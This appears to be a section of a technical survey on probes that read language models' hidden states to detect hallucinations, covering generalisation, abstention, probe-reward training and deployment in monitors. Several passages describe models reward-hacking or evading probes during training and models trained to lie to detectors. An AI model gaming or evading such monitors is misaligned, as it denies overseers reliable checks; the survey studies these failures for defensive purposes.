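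*PARALLAX* has other errors that make its exact figures hard to trust. DRIFT's score on MedHallu is 0.55 in one table and 0.89 in another. The reference list credits *A Single Direction of Truth*, by O'Neill and colleagues, to a different author, and credits another paper to "Various Authors". The warning about HaluEval is sound, but the scores are a weak basis for ranking methods.

### Transfer to other datasets

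A probe that detects truth should work on any subject. Orgad and colleagues checked this by training probes on each of ten datasets and testing them on the other nine. They scored transfer generously, counting an AUROC of 0.4 as 0.6 in case the signal had reversed, and using the layer and token that worked best on the test dataset. Most scores for Mistral-7B-Instruct were above 0.5, as earlier work had found.

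Orgad and colleagues then compared the transferred probes with a simple baseline, the model's lowest logit for any token in the exact answer. The probes rarely did better than this baseline, which needs no training. The exceptions were transfers within a group of three factual question datasets and within a group of three common-sense datasets. They conclude that models have several skill-specific signals of correctness instead of a universal one.

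This result is consistent with Kossen and colleagues' finding that probes trained to predict disagreement transfer better than probes trained to predict correctness. But the result doesn't prove that the transferred probes detect uncertainty, since two detectors can have the same AUROC and catch different errors.

Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, found a worse drop. A linear probe on Llama 2 7B scored 0.80 on RAGTruth but 0.51 on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset. SAPLMA fell from 0.75 to 0.55. The detectors probably relied on recognising RAGTruth's data-description task, which has by far the highest hallucination rate. Labelling every answer from that task, and no others, as hallucinated scored 0.71, and a linear probe could identify the task's structured input perfectly. SQuAD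 has no such input, so this shortcut doesn't work there.

Linear probes also failed to transfer between tasks within RAGTruth. On summaries, the probe trained on question answering scored 0.53 and the one trained on data descriptions scored 0.45. But these probes reached only 0.56 to 0.60 even on the tasks they were trained for. *Grounding Probes* did much better on the same three tasks by using more training answers and averaging over all the answer's tokens. The experiment shows that weak probes depend on shortcuts, but these probes had learned too little to show how well a strong one would transfer.

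The same problem affects the transfer table in *PARALLAX*. Of its 30 scores for moving DRIFT to a different dataset, 26 are between 0.45 and 0.60. However, the probes in that table also did much worse on their own datasets than in the main results, scoring 0.40 on MedHallu and 0.44 on RAGTruth. The one apparent success is 0.73 from HaluEval to HaluBench, but HaluBench consists mostly of HaluEval.

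The probes that Obeso and colleagues trained on long answers, however, transferred to trivia and even to mathematics. They also passed the test that most of Orgad and colleagues' probes failed. With Llama-3.3-70B, the linear probe clearly beat the best token-probability signal on both HealthBench and MATH. On MATH with the 8B model, semantic entropy did as well as the probe, so the transferred signal there could still be uncertainty.

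The difference most likely comes from the training data. Obeso and colleagues used answers on thousands of subjects, and no single shortcut works on all of them. Orgad and colleagues trained each probe on one dataset, and they suggest more varied training. But no experiment here varies the number of subjects while holding the number of labels fixed. A developer should therefore treat a probe as untested on a new kind of text, even if that text resembles the old kind.

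### Uncertainty and difficulty

Orgad and colleagues also tested which kinds of error probes detect best. They sampled 30 answers to each TriviaQA question, grouped the questions by the pattern of answers, and trained a probe to recognise each pattern from the hidden states of the model's most probable answer. Across four models, the AUROC was 0.84 to 0.90 for questions with more than ten different answers, but only 0.59 to 0.67 for questions where the model gave the same wrong answer at least half the time. The probes therefore detected scattered answers much better than repeated mistakes, as one would expect if they rely largely on the model's uncertainty.

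It doesn't supply all of it, because Wang's probes could still partly separate right answers from wrong ones when all eight further samples agreed.

In *PARALLAX*, a method based on how much hidden states vary across ten completions scored 0.27 on TruthfulQA, far below chance. Hussain and Kantarcioglu attribute this to confident errors, saying that common myths produce low variance and so reverse the signal. But each question appears twice, once with a right answer and once with a wrong one. If both copies share the same completions, they have the same variance, so it can't be lower for the wrong answer.

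The way they split the data is a more likely cause. They balanced the training and test sets by label but do not mention keeping both copies of a question together. A probe with thousands of weights can memorise that a certain pattern of variance belongs to a wrong answer. If the other copy is in the test set, it has the same pattern but the opposite label, so the probe gets it wrong. This would push the AUROC well below 0.5 even without any signal about myths.

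Difficulty is easier to rule out as the whole explanation. Orgad and colleagues used a probe to choose the best of 30 answers to the same question, which keeps difficulty constant. Accuracy improved on all three tasks they tried, by as much as 30 to 40 percentage points in some groups of questions where the model had no preference for the correct answer. Taking the most common answer fails on those groups almost by definition, which makes the probe look good by comparison. The overall improvement is stronger evidence, and it shows that the probe can sometimes pick out a correct answer that the model rarely gives, so it isn't just repeating the model's output probabilities.

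### Known and unknown entities

Models often invent details about people and works they have learned little about, so a signal of familiarity would predict many errors. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) gives direct evidence of such a signal. It uses sparse autoencoders, which break hidden states into a large set of features with only a few active at once. Some features respond to whether the model recognises a name, such as an athlete's or a film's.

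The experiments also changed the features' strength, which could make the model refuse to answer questions about entities it knew, or make up attributes of unknown entities when it would otherwise have refused. The autoencoders were trained on the base model, before its chat training, but the features still affected refusals in the chat model. This suggests that chat training reused an existing mechanism. The features also disrupted the attention that normally carries facts about an entity to the last token, where the model needs them to answer.

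A probe could reach a respectable score from familiarity alone. Suppose an answer contains 50 details about well-known people, 10% of them wrong, and 50 about obscure people, 60% of them wrong. That makes 35 errors, 30 of which concern obscure people, and 65 correct details, 45 of which concern well-known people. A detector that only recognises obscure people gets credit as follows:

- The error is about an obscure person and the correct detail about a well-known one: 30/35 × 45/65 = 0.59.
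- Both are about the same kind of person, and the tie counts as half: (30/35 × 20/65 + 5/35 × 45/65) ÷ 2 = 0.18.

The detector has an AUROC of 0.77 even though it can't tell a true detail about anyone from a false one. It would flag every correct fact about an obscure scientist and miss a wrong birth year for Marie Curie. It would also miss the false claim "NeXT bought Apple in 1997", because both companies are famous.

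A researcher could measure how much of an entity probe's AUROC comes from familiarity by recalculating it using only pairs of details about the same person or paper. The labels that Obeso and colleagues collected would allow a close approximation, since each long answer mixes true and false details. Their main scores pool items from all answers, so a probe's AUROC improves when it rates details about obscure subjects as more likely to be hallucinated than details about famous ones.

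### Negation and belief

The philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann object, partly on experimental grounds, to the idea that these probes detect what a model represents as true. According to a summary by Dubanowska and colleagues, SAPLMA's accuracy fell to chance when the test sentences contained negations. The probe may have learned a property such as "true and contains no negation", which fits the training data just as well as "true".

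They raised a similar problem with contrast-consistent search, a method from 2022 that needs no labels. It looks for a direction in which a statement and its negation get opposite scores, by minimising

loss = (p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

where p⁺ is the score of the statement and p⁻ that of its negation. The first term is zero when the two scores add up to 1, and the second is zero when one of them is 0. Now take a probe that gives 1 to every sentence without "not" and 0 to every sentence with it. Its loss is (1 + 0 − 1)² + 0 = 0, the lowest possible, although it pays no attention to truth. The method adjusts the hidden states beforehand to remove this difference, but Levinstein and Herrmann found that its probes could still pick up negation. Truth satisfies the consistency rules, and so do many other properties.

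*Still no Lie Detector for LLMs* raises a conceptual objection about how anyone could check that a probe reads belief. People reveal their beliefs through many kinds of actions, while a language model only produces tokens or token probabilities. Anything in the prompt can affect these outputs, including a request to say what the model really thinks. Economists have a milder version of this problem when the wording of a survey question hints at the answer.

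Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), at the UK's AI Security Institute, built 13 models that lie about beliefs visible in their written reasoning. In *Did you lie?*, they report that detectors that read hidden states or token probabilities did much worse on these models than on models that had only been told to lie. The study is about lying, not hallucination, but it shows how much it can matter to test detectors against separate evidence of what a model believes, which researchers rarely have.

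*Truth is not a direction* (Jansma, 2026) argues mathematically that any truth probe must be wrong about at least one sentence that describes it. An example is "The truth probe's score for this sentence evaluates to FALSE." This sentence is true if the probe outputs "false" and false if it outputs "true", so the probe is wrong either way. Jansma tested such sentences on a small probe for Qwen3.5-4B and got erratic scores, although the probe had classified 94% of 36 ordinary test sentences correctly. This limit has no bearing on whether a probe can detect a fabricated citation.

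Levinstein and Herrmann's objection is also less damaging to hallucination detection than to claims about belief. The Kondo reference is false whatever the model believes, and a probe that flags most such references is useful even if it detects familiarity. But if we don't know which property the probe learned, we can't predict whether it will work on sentences with negations, and we have to test it on each new kind of text.

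### Probes that follow a persona

Ghosh (November 2026), in *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, separated what is true from what a speaker would say by prompting Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo models to answer as a European scholar living in 1500. The models affirmed 41% to 89% of a set of falsehoods that people believed at the time, compared with 3% to 6% without the role. The truth probes' scores for these falsehoods also moved towards "true".

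The facts had not changed, so the probes were at least partly responding to what the assigned speaker would accept. A role might also raise a probe's scores for every statement, true or false. *when role playing do models believe what they say* describes a control for this, which compares falsehoods the character would have believed with falsehoods on the same subject that the character would have rejected. Both kinds are false today, so a difference in their scores can't come from present-day truth.

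These probes learned from simple true and false statements, and a probe trained on a model's own errors might behave differently. A model can also invent a reference without playing a role. But many products give a model a role in its instructions, and a developer can't assume that a threshold set without a role will still be right.

### Reading a signal and using it

Ghosh next tested whether the model's answers depended on the directions that the probes read. For a direction u of length 1, the usual way to remove it from a hidden state h is

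h′ = h − (u·h)u

which leaves the probe nothing to read along u. If the role changed the answers through this direction, removing it should bring back the normal answers. It reduced the role's effect by only 0% to 13%. If the role had raised the share of affirmed falsehoods from 5% to 65%, a 13% reduction would bring it down to about 57%.

Ghosh then tried a probe at the position where the model gives its answer. The probe's scores correlated with the answers at 0.82 to 0.94 but accounted for only 1% to 18% of the role's effect. Ghosh tested only linear probes, and is fairly confident that the effect occurs in all four model families but less sure of the mechanism.

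A probe can predict a model's answers accurately without reading what causes them. Suppose a hidden state has two numbers that are always equal, and later layers use only the second to choose between "true" and "false". A probe on the first number predicts every answer. If a researcher sets that number to zero, the probe stops working, but the model's answers stay the same. The first number predicted the answers only because a common source set both numbers.

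The opposite mistake is also possible. If later layers used both numbers but needed only one, no matter which, removing the first would change nothing even though the model had been using it. Ghosh's result therefore shows only that the probes' directions were not necessary for most of the effect, not that the model ignored them.

Testing a direction by adding it can also mislead, because a large enough addition can change the output even if the model doesn't normally use that direction for the task. Marks and Tegmark found a strong effect even with a direction learned from non-factual text. The best evidence combines both tests, showing that removing a signal weakens the behaviour and that restoring it at the strength it has in ordinary text brings the behaviour back.

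A probe can flag errors using a signal that doesn't cause them. Whether the signal affects the answer matters more if a developer wants to change the answer by changing the signal. It may also affect how long the probe keeps working. Further training can alter a direction that the model doesn't use without affecting its answers, so ordinary benchmarks wouldn't show that the probe had stopped working.

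## Abstaining, correcting and training with probe scores

A program can use a probe's score to stop an answer, make the model recheck a detail, or train the model. In this section, "hallucination" means a false answer or a false claim within a long answer.

### Stopping at the first high score

Obeso and colleagues tested abstention, the simplest use of probe scores, on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. They used LoRA probes trained with the strong KL penalty, which barely change the model's writing. If any token's score passed a threshold, the program stopped the answer and replaced it with a response such as "I don't know". Without monitoring, Llama-3.3-70B attempted about 80% of the questions and got under 30% of those right. Lower thresholds raised accuracy but left fewer questions answered.

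The table shows the effect of a threshold of 0.5. The last two columns follow from the other figures.

| Model | Questions attempted | Accuracy when attempted | Correct answers lost | Wrong answers avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.1% → 19.1% | 27.9% → 50.4% | 55% | 83% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.1% → 2.2% | 19.7% → 48.8% | 46% | 86% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 29.5% → 7.6% | 18.6% → 37.6% | 48% | 80% |
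| Gemma-2-9B | 59.8% → 9.2% | 9.1% → 23.2% | 61% | 87% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 79.4% → 11.2% | 5.5% → 11.3% | 71% | 87% |

Obeso and colleagues conclude that the method is impractical for now because reducing errors meaningfully also loses about half the correct answers. The more harm a wrong answer does, the more acceptable this trade is. *Trust or Abstain?* (2026), which uses two probes to decide when a retrieval system should decline to answer, gives 1 point for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention. Under this scoring, the unmonitored 70B model scores −337 per 1,000 SimpleQA questions, with 212 correct answers and 549 wrong ones. With the probe, it gives 96 correct answers and 95 wrong ones, which raises its score to 1, barely above the 0 it would get by refusing every question.

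Abstention works much better when the probe is more accurate. In *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on puzzles that ask for an equation combining given numbers to reach a target. A linear probe that read the end of the model's reasoning had an AUROC of 0.98. About 55% of all answers were correct. Keeping only the half with the best scores raised this to 98% and retained nearly nine-tenths of the correct answers.

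Some of the benefit of abstaining may not require hidden states. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) ranked 614 answers and accepted the top-ranked 70%. Accuracy on the accepted answers was 92.6% with a probe that used hidden states and surface features of the text, and 88.4% with the surface features alone.

Stopping at the first high score is a poor rule for long answers. If a detector wrongly flags 10% of correct details, and its false alarms are independent, an answer with 50 correct details has only a 0.5% chance of reaching the user. Dealing with each flagged detail separately makes more sense.

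### Correcting a claim and grading the repair

In February 2026, Prasad and colleagues at Goodfire combined correction with training in a method they call reinforcement learning from feature rewards. In reinforcement learning, a model produces several outputs, a reward function scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Here the scores come mainly from probes on Gemma-3-12B:

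1. The localisation probe finds each checkable claim, and the classification probe estimates the probability that it is false.
2. If the probability is at least 0.7, a separate prompt asks the model to maintain, retract or correct the claim.
3. A retraction probe or a correction probe grades the repair.

In one example, the model invented a 2018 paper on thermoelectric materials, then retracted the claim by writing that it didn't know the paper and that the reader should check the citation. A correction must also supply the right information, which is harder. When the untrained model tried to repair false claims, Gemini 2.5 Pro judged 69% of its retractions successful but only 15% of its corrections. The two reward probes were trained on about 630,000 of these grades.

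The reward function has several safeguards. Gemma itself checks each repair's style, and an illegible repair gets −0.2 while a vague one gets 0. Otherwise the reward is the probe's estimate of whether the repair succeeded, with a maximum of 0.65 for retractions and 0.95 for corrections. A further adjustment pushes the model towards 60% corrections and 40% retractions.

The results during training show why that balance mattered. After 60 of the 360 training steps, the model retracted about half of the errors the probe flagged but corrected under 3% of them, apparently because it had learned the easier skill first. By the end, it corrected 17% and retracted 36%, up from 4% and 13% before training.

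### Where the 58% reduction comes from

Prasad and colleagues tested the system on 999 LongFact++ prompts not used in training. Gemini counted the false claims using web search. The table gives averages per answer over three runs, calculated from their detailed results, so rounding puts some rows off by 0.1.

| System | False claims written | Repaired | True claims wrongly changed | Errors left | Reduction |
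|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, no monitor | 17.5 | – | – | 17.5 | – |
| Untrained, repairs placed in the text | 13.0 | 1.7 | 0.7 | 12.0 | 31% |
| Trained, repairs kept separate | 15.8 | 5.0 | 1.3 | 12.0 | 31% |
| Trained, repairs placed in the text | 9.7 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 7.6 | 57% |
| Trained, in the text, best of 32 repairs | 9.6 | 3.1 | 0.9 | 7.4 | 58% |

The overall 58% reduction has three parts. Training changed the model's ordinary writing, which lowered the count from 17.5 to 15.8 (10 points). This was a side effect, because the rewards applied only to repairs. Placing repairs in the text as the model wrote lowered the count further, to 9.6 (35 points). The repairs themselves account for the last 13 points, after subtracting the true claims that the model wrongly changed.

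The 35 points arise because the model's repairs are in its context when it continues writing. It can then avoid building on an earlier mistake, and its later claims may also become more cautious. Even without training, the model wrote about a quarter fewer false claims under the same monitor, so a developer could get just over half of the total reduction with the two detection probes and a prompt. Deploying the trained model without the monitor would give only the 10% reduction.

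Using the probes to select from 32 candidate repairs adds only about one point to the trained system, much less than reinforcement learning adds. Prasad and colleagues also fine-tuned Gemma directly on the graded repairs. That model reached 39% with repairs in the text, but they tested it in only one run.

Training also made the model much less likely to maintain a true claim that the classification probe had wrongly flagged. The untrained model maintained such claims 29% to 44% of the time, depending on the run, while the trained model almost never did. This is because the reward function gives nothing for maintaining a claim, even a true one. Prasad and colleagues fairly count each change to a true claim as a new error in their calculation, but the system still depends almost entirely on the classification probe to protect correct text.

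### How they counted errors, and what the answers lost

Prasad and colleagues count a claim as a hallucination only if Gemini found it to be false. They leave out claims that Gemini couldn't confirm, though Obeso and colleagues count such details, and claims on which two checks by Gemini disagreed. Such claims made up 12% of the training data. A model could therefore lower its score by replacing checkable errors with uncheckable ones, and the results don't show how many uncheckable claims the trained model made.

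Shorter or vaguer answers don't fully explain the drop in false claims. The trained model made 63.4 claims per answer, compared with the original's 63.6, and this fell to 59.1 with repairs in the text. False claims fell by more than the total did, so the number of claims not marked false rose from about 46 to 49.5. Some of the added claims may be uncheckable or come from the repairs.

*Baichuan-M3* (2026), a report on a medical model, warns that a model rewarded for a low hallucination rate can pad its answers with true but unimportant statements. Padding lowers the rate without removing any errors, a problem that counting errors per answer avoids.

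The repairs lose detail. Of the 3.1 errors the model repaired per answer, it retracted 1.9, which warns the reader but supplies no replacement. It corrected the other 1.2, but some of the corrections are vague. In one that Gemini graded as fixed, the model replaced an invented study, "Weinberg et al. (2010)", with a statement that numerous studies support the general point.

The repaired answers may also be unpleasant to read, because the false claim stays in the text, followed by a phrase such as "actually, let me check that". Gemini rated the trained model's answers higher than the original's in 50.9% of comparisons, but that test used answers without repairs in the text. In about 3% of answers with repairs, a wrong retraction near the start disrupted the rest of the answer. In one answer about *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, a real court case, the model corrected a detail,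 then denied knowing the case, and went on discussing it while retracting each new statement.

A further weakness is that Gemini both labeled the probes' training data and graded the final system, using the same instructions and tools. If Gemini regularly misjudges some kind of claim, the probes can learn that mistake, and Gemini will then grade it as correct. Prasad and colleagues checked more than 500 examples by hand but give no agreement rate.

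### The cost compared with a searching judge

Prasad and colleagues claim that their method is about 90 times cheaper than grading repairs with web searches. Each of the first 300 steps of reinforcement learning used 32,768 repairs. Gemini charged $35 per thousand web searches, so grading every repair with one search would have cost $344,064. Running the reward pipeline took 12.43 hours on 128 Nvidia H200 chips, which cost about $3,818 at $2.40 per chip per hour.

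This comparison leaves out the cost of the labels used to train the probes. Gemini checked about 5 million claims twice, ten at a time, and graded about 660,000 repairs. If each request also cost 3.5 cents, the labels cost nearly $60,000. With that cost included, the first training run would be only five or six times cheaper than using Gemini throughout. Later runs on the same model could reuse the probes, and fewer labels might have been enough.

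There are alternatives to probes besides a judge that searches the web. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) compares each answer with retrieved documents and gives a reward of 1 if it finds no error and 0 otherwise. Prasad and colleagues compared their probes with Gemma's own grades, which need no search. They had the untrained model write 256 repairs for each flagged error. Choosing among these by probe gave a successful repair 34% of the time, compared with 22% when choosing by Gemma's grades.

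### Learning to satisfy the probe

The main objection to training on a probe's score is that the model may learn to score well on the probe without becoming more accurate. *goodfire and training on interpretability*, a February 2026 post, applies this objection to Goodfire's work, arguing that optimising against a tool for reading a model eventually degrades the tool. This could happen if the model changed its hidden states so that the probe no longer detected errors, or if it learned to write text that the probe scores well whether or not the text is true.

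*Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) reports that, in earlier work, training with lie detectors produced honesty in some set-ups and evasion in others. It also cites a 2025 finding that models can learn to evade linear probes during reinforcement learning, but that probes that use attention, as Goodfire's do, are harder to evade.

Prasad and colleagues reply first that their reward probes read a frozen copy of the original model. The model in training writes repairs and the frozen copy processes them, so the model in training can affect its reward only through the text of those repairs. This prevents the first kind of evasion during training but not the second.

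The second kind failed badly on Yeung and Ramaswamy's puzzles. When they used their accurate probe as the only reward, its average score rose from 0.45 to 0.99 over 100 steps, while the share of correct answers fell from 57% to 32%. In a second run, which started from an earlier version of the model, every answer came to use at least three of seven stylistic markers, such as "let me" and "step by step", compared with 15% of answers under ordinary training. Asked to make 25 from 62, 58, 89 and 68, the model wrote (62 − 58) × (89 − 68), which is 84. Correct answers in the original training data tended to have this style, and the probe had learned to give it high scores.

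Their probe also read a copy of the model, but they updated the copy to the latest version each round, so the safeguard was weaker than Goodfire's. A permanently frozen copy might not have stopped the model from imitating a style either. Multiplying the probe's score by the result of an exact arithmetic check prevented the collapse, but factual claims have no such check.

A probe can reward mistaken steps even without this kind of imitation. *PAIR* (2026), which trains agents with probe rewards, found that hidden states reflect whether a step fits what came before. A probe may therefore give a high score to a step that is consistent with an earlier mistake. *PAIR* corrects for this with a second signal taken from the model's attention.

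There is good evidence that Goodfire's model did more than learn to score well on its probes. The share of correctly flagged errors that it successfully repaired rose from 17% to 52% according to Gemini's grades, which were not part of the reward. But in Yeung and Ramaswamy's first run, the probe's score and true accuracy stayed close for about 30 steps and then diverged, so a good result at one point may not last with more training. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that further optimisation could change their result.

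### Whether a probe still works after training

Prasad and colleagues also argue that the probes still worked after the model was trained. They had the reward probes choose the best of 32 repairs, using hidden states from either the original model or the trained one, and about 55% of the chosen repairs succeeded in each case. This is weak evidence, because a single repair from the trained model, selected without the probes, already succeeded 52% of the time, so even a useless probe might have scored close to 55%.

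The evidence is clearer for the detection probes, which caught 62% of the original model's false claims and 61% of the trained model's when repairs stayed out of the text. This shows that the probes kept working after ordinary changes to the model. However, training never rewarded the model for avoiding detection, so the result doesn't show whether they would keep working if it did.

These results all come from one 12-billion-parameter model and one collection of prompts, each asking for as many details as possible. They show that a probe can serve as a useful reward under these safeguards for 360 steps, but not how often the method would fail on other models, other kinds of text or over longer training. In their online summary, Prasad and colleagues call the survival of the probes "only a first data point".

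Other work suggests that training a model often degrades a probe's threshold more than its ranking. Yeung and Ramaswamy fitted a probe before reinforcement learning on correct answers. After the training, it scored 0.953, against 0.982 for a newly fitted probe. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) fitted a probe to tell whether a problem's answer could be derived from the information given, then trained the model until it gave the same verdict on every problem. The old probe still had an AUROC of about 0.90 to 0.99. But in the runs with the easier problems, its average score for underivable ones had risen above the original cutoff of zero, so it would label most of them derivable.

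Using a probe as the training target can also make it stop flagging bad outputs. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), this happened to a frozen probe because all its scores fell below its threshold, although a new probe could still have separated the bad outputs from the rest.

The direction that best separates two classes can also move during ordinary training. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) compared the directions that separate reasoning from memorisation before and after reinforcement learning. The average cosine similarity between the old and new directions was 0.45, an angle of about 63 degrees, and the change was largest near the middle of the network, where many hallucination probes read. A probe trained before such a change may still rank answers well, since different directions can separate the same classes. To test the ranking and reset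 the threshold, a developer needs labelled answers from the updated model.

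## Whether hallucination probes are used in deployed systems

A search of research papers and company research posts found no public evidence of a hallucination probe in a deployed product. In this section, "hallucination" covers both false text and text that its source does not support. Google and the Japanese technology company Rakuten both run probes on messages from real users, but for other purposes. The search did not cover the 2026 system cards and product pages of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, or IBM's Granite adapters, any of which could describe such a probe. A company could also use a hallucination probe without announcing it, for example to decide when its chatbot should search the web.

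### What counts as deployment

A probe is deployed if it runs on real users' traffic in a live service, whether or not those users see its scores. Demonstrations on test questions, released code, vendors' offers and use in training do not count as deployment.

Research papers often use "deployed" more loosely. *Grounding Probes* calls its fitted formula "the deployed probe" because it combines all the preparation steps into a single weighted sum that runs in under half a millisecond. The paper tests that formula on a benchmark. *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (2026) argues for "deployment feasibility" from speed tests, in which the probes took 1.3 to 6.7 milliseconds and generating an answer took 4.3 seconds. These tests show that the probes are fast enough for a product, but they aren't evidence that any product uses them.

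### Google's probes in Gemini

The strongest public evidence that probes of any kind have been deployed comes from Google DeepMind. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report that Google has put probes into user-facing versions of Gemini to detect attempts to misuse the model for cyberattacks. The probes in their experiments read only the user's prompt, so they could not check an answer for factual errors. The experiments used Gemini 2.5 Flash and informed the design of the deployed probes, which may differ in detail.

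Much of the engineering dealt with long prompts. Gemini accepts prompts of up to about a million tokens, and training a probe on prompts that long cost 22 times as much as training on short ones, because the hidden states didn't fit in the chips' memory. Kramár and colleagues therefore looked for a probe design that could learn from short prompts and still work on long ones.

The simplest design, a linear probe averaged over the whole prompt, cannot detect a short harmful passage in a long prompt. Suppose that 10 tokens of a 100,000-token prompt score 5 and all the others score −1. The average is −0.9994, almost the same as for a harmless prompt. The selected design takes a weighted average within each run of ten tokens and uses the highest result, which here is 5. On very long prompts, it missed 3% of the harmful requests, compared with 99% for the averaging probe, and flagged 1.2% of the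 harmless prompts, although its training data contained only short prompts.

The threshold also needed care, because nearly all of Gemini's users ask for harmless things. Kramár and colleagues chose the threshold that minimised a weighted average of error rates:

Σ wᵢ·errorᵢ / Σ wᵢ

The weight w was 50 for false alarms on ordinary prompts, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on legitimate security questions. One extra percentage point of false alarms on ordinary prompts counted as much as ten points of missed attacks. At the resulting threshold, the selected probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts.

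They also paired the probe with a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Prompts that score below a lower threshold on the probe pass, those above an upper threshold are flagged, and Flash judges the rest. The probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as Flash. When about 8% of prompts were sent to Flash, the combination had a lower error rate than either alone, although the statistical uncertainty was large. These error rates come from test sets, some built from real users' prompts, not from the live service.

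### Other probes on live traffic

Rakuten uses probes to find personal data, such as names and phone numbers, in users' messages to its AI agents, so that it can remove the data before further processing. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025), written by staff of both companies, describes the system. A separate model, Llama 3.1 8B, reads each message, a sparse autoencoder breaks the model's hidden states into features, and the probe reads those features. The probe reached an F1 of 0.96, compared with 0.51 when the researchers asked the same model to find the data. Language models that did about as well as the probe cost 10 to 500 times as much.

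Rakuten's system has the same basic design as the observer probes that check text against a source, so a company can run that design in a live product. But Rakuten's system detects personal data, such as phone numbers, which is usually recognisable from the text alone. A false date can't be recognised this way because it looks just like a true one.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) found that combining linear probes with separate classifier models improved misuse detection, but this finding alone doesn't show that the probes run on live traffic. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes probes as the first layer of monitoring for misaligned behaviour on the company's internal traffic.

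In November 2026, Alfano, Stein and colleagues at Reflection AI described a probe for the company's 501-billion-parameter model, Beam, in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*. With its threshold set to flag at most 5% of harmless validation sessions, the probe detected 93% of the harmful passages in a held-out test. These tests used recorded sessions, so they are not evidence of another deployment. The paper's table of seven representative probes includes only one hallucination detector, the research probe by Obeso and colleagues.

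### Candidates for a deployed hallucination probe

Companies have worked on hallucination probes, but their published results come from research rather than deployed systems. Baseten, which hosts AI models for other businesses, published *Do transformers notice their own mistakes?* (Jayasekara, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025), a post about the observer experiments on news summaries and short stories. The post gives benchmark scores but does not report any use in Baseten's products.

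Prasad and colleagues at Goodfire used hallucination probes to train a model and to correct its answers in a test set-up, but they report no live use. Goodfire's *Customer Stories* offers "inference-time monitors", which run while a model is answering, but this general offer doesn't show that any customer uses them to catch hallucinations. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) is about detecting when models cheat on tasks, not when they make factual errors.

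Software that could run a hallucination probe in a product now exists. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) presents a free library that passes a model's hidden states to a probe while the model answers and can stop the answer if the probe detects a problem. The library contains no trained probes, so users have to supply their own.

| Source | What the probe detects | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Kramár and colleagues | Cyber misuse | Deployed in Gemini |
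| Goodfire, with Rakuten | Personal data | Deployed in Rakuten's AI agents |
| OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour | Internal traffic |
| Obeso and colleagues | Hallucinations | Demonstration |
| *Grounding Probes* | Hallucinations | Demonstration |
| Jayasekara and colleagues | Hallucinations | Demonstration |
| Prasad and colleagues | Hallucinations | Training and demonstration |
| Khatri | Whatever the user's probe detects | Released code |
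| Goodfire, *Customer Stories* | Not specified | Vendor's offer |

### Fitting a probe into serving software

Reading hidden states is easy in a research program that handles one request at a time. Products use programs such as vLLM, which process tokens from many users together. In one step, the hidden states might form a table with five rows, three from user A's prompt and one each from the answers to users B and C. If B's answer then ends and A's begins, the next step has two rows, and C's newest token is in the second row instead of the fifth. Khatri's library works out which user each row belongs to at every step, because a probe could otherwise stop the wrong user's answer.

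The library also has to give the probe the full hidden state, which it was trained to read. In Llama-family models, vLLM postpones an addition from the end of one layer to the start of the next, so a simple recording program would capture only the output of the feed-forward network. Khatri adds the missing part back and checks that the result matches the hidden states from ordinary research software to within 0.1%.

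vLLM cannot cancel a request in the middle of a step, so the model writes at least one more token after the probe flags a problem. If vLLM has to wait for a slow probe, every user in the batch waits too. Khatri labels the vLLM part experimental and has validated it only with a single model worker, whereas the largest models need several. The published speed tests ran GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on a laptop processor. Eight small neural-network probes added about 2.7% to the time per token, but this is weak evidence of the slowdown for a large model on fast chips.

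Alfano and colleagues measured that case with their own software. When the probe shared the model's four chips and 64 users were active, output fell by 4.8% and the typical wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. With a fifth chip for the probe, output fell by only 0.6%. A company with good engineers can evidently run a probe on a large model with a modest slowdown, so serving software is unlikely to be the main reason for the lack of known hallucination probes in deployed systems.

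### Access and retraining

To use a hallucination probe, a company that rents a closed model has to run a second, open model as an observer, which adds cost and introduces gaps in knowledge. The developers of closed models don't have this problem and are in the best position to deploy a probe.

Developers have to maintain the probe each time they update the model. Alfano and colleagues note that their probe works with only one model and one fixed policy. Khatri warns that a new model version or even a new prompt template can make a probe less accurate. Obeso and colleagues published their labelled answers for other developers to reuse, which reduces the work of training a new hallucination probe but not of testing it on the updated model.

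### Shifting topics

A threshold that suits questions about contract law may not suit questions about football, and users of a general chatbot may ask about both. With one fixed threshold, meant to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions, the Beam probe flagged 0.6% of them in a public collection of coding sessions, 2.5% in the researchers' synthetic data and 6.9% in data from deployment. A hallucination probe probably faces a wider range of material than the Beam probe, because a factual error can occur in an answer on any subject.

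Real traffic can also differ from the training data in form. Rakuten's probes were trained on synthetic messages to avoid using users' private data. On real messages, probes trained directly on the hidden states did much worse than those trained on the autoencoder's features. This result surprised Goodfire. Earlier studies had mostly found no advantage in using autoencoder features, so the result may not hold for other tasks.

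Jayasekara and colleagues improved detection on new material by briefly training the observer model on 1,000 correct stories of the kind it would later check, then refitting the probe. This raised F1 from 0.75 to 0.89 for Gemma-2-9B. The training needs only correct text, which is easy to collect in many fields, but refitting the probe still requires labelled examples of errors.

### False alarms and the cost of confirming them

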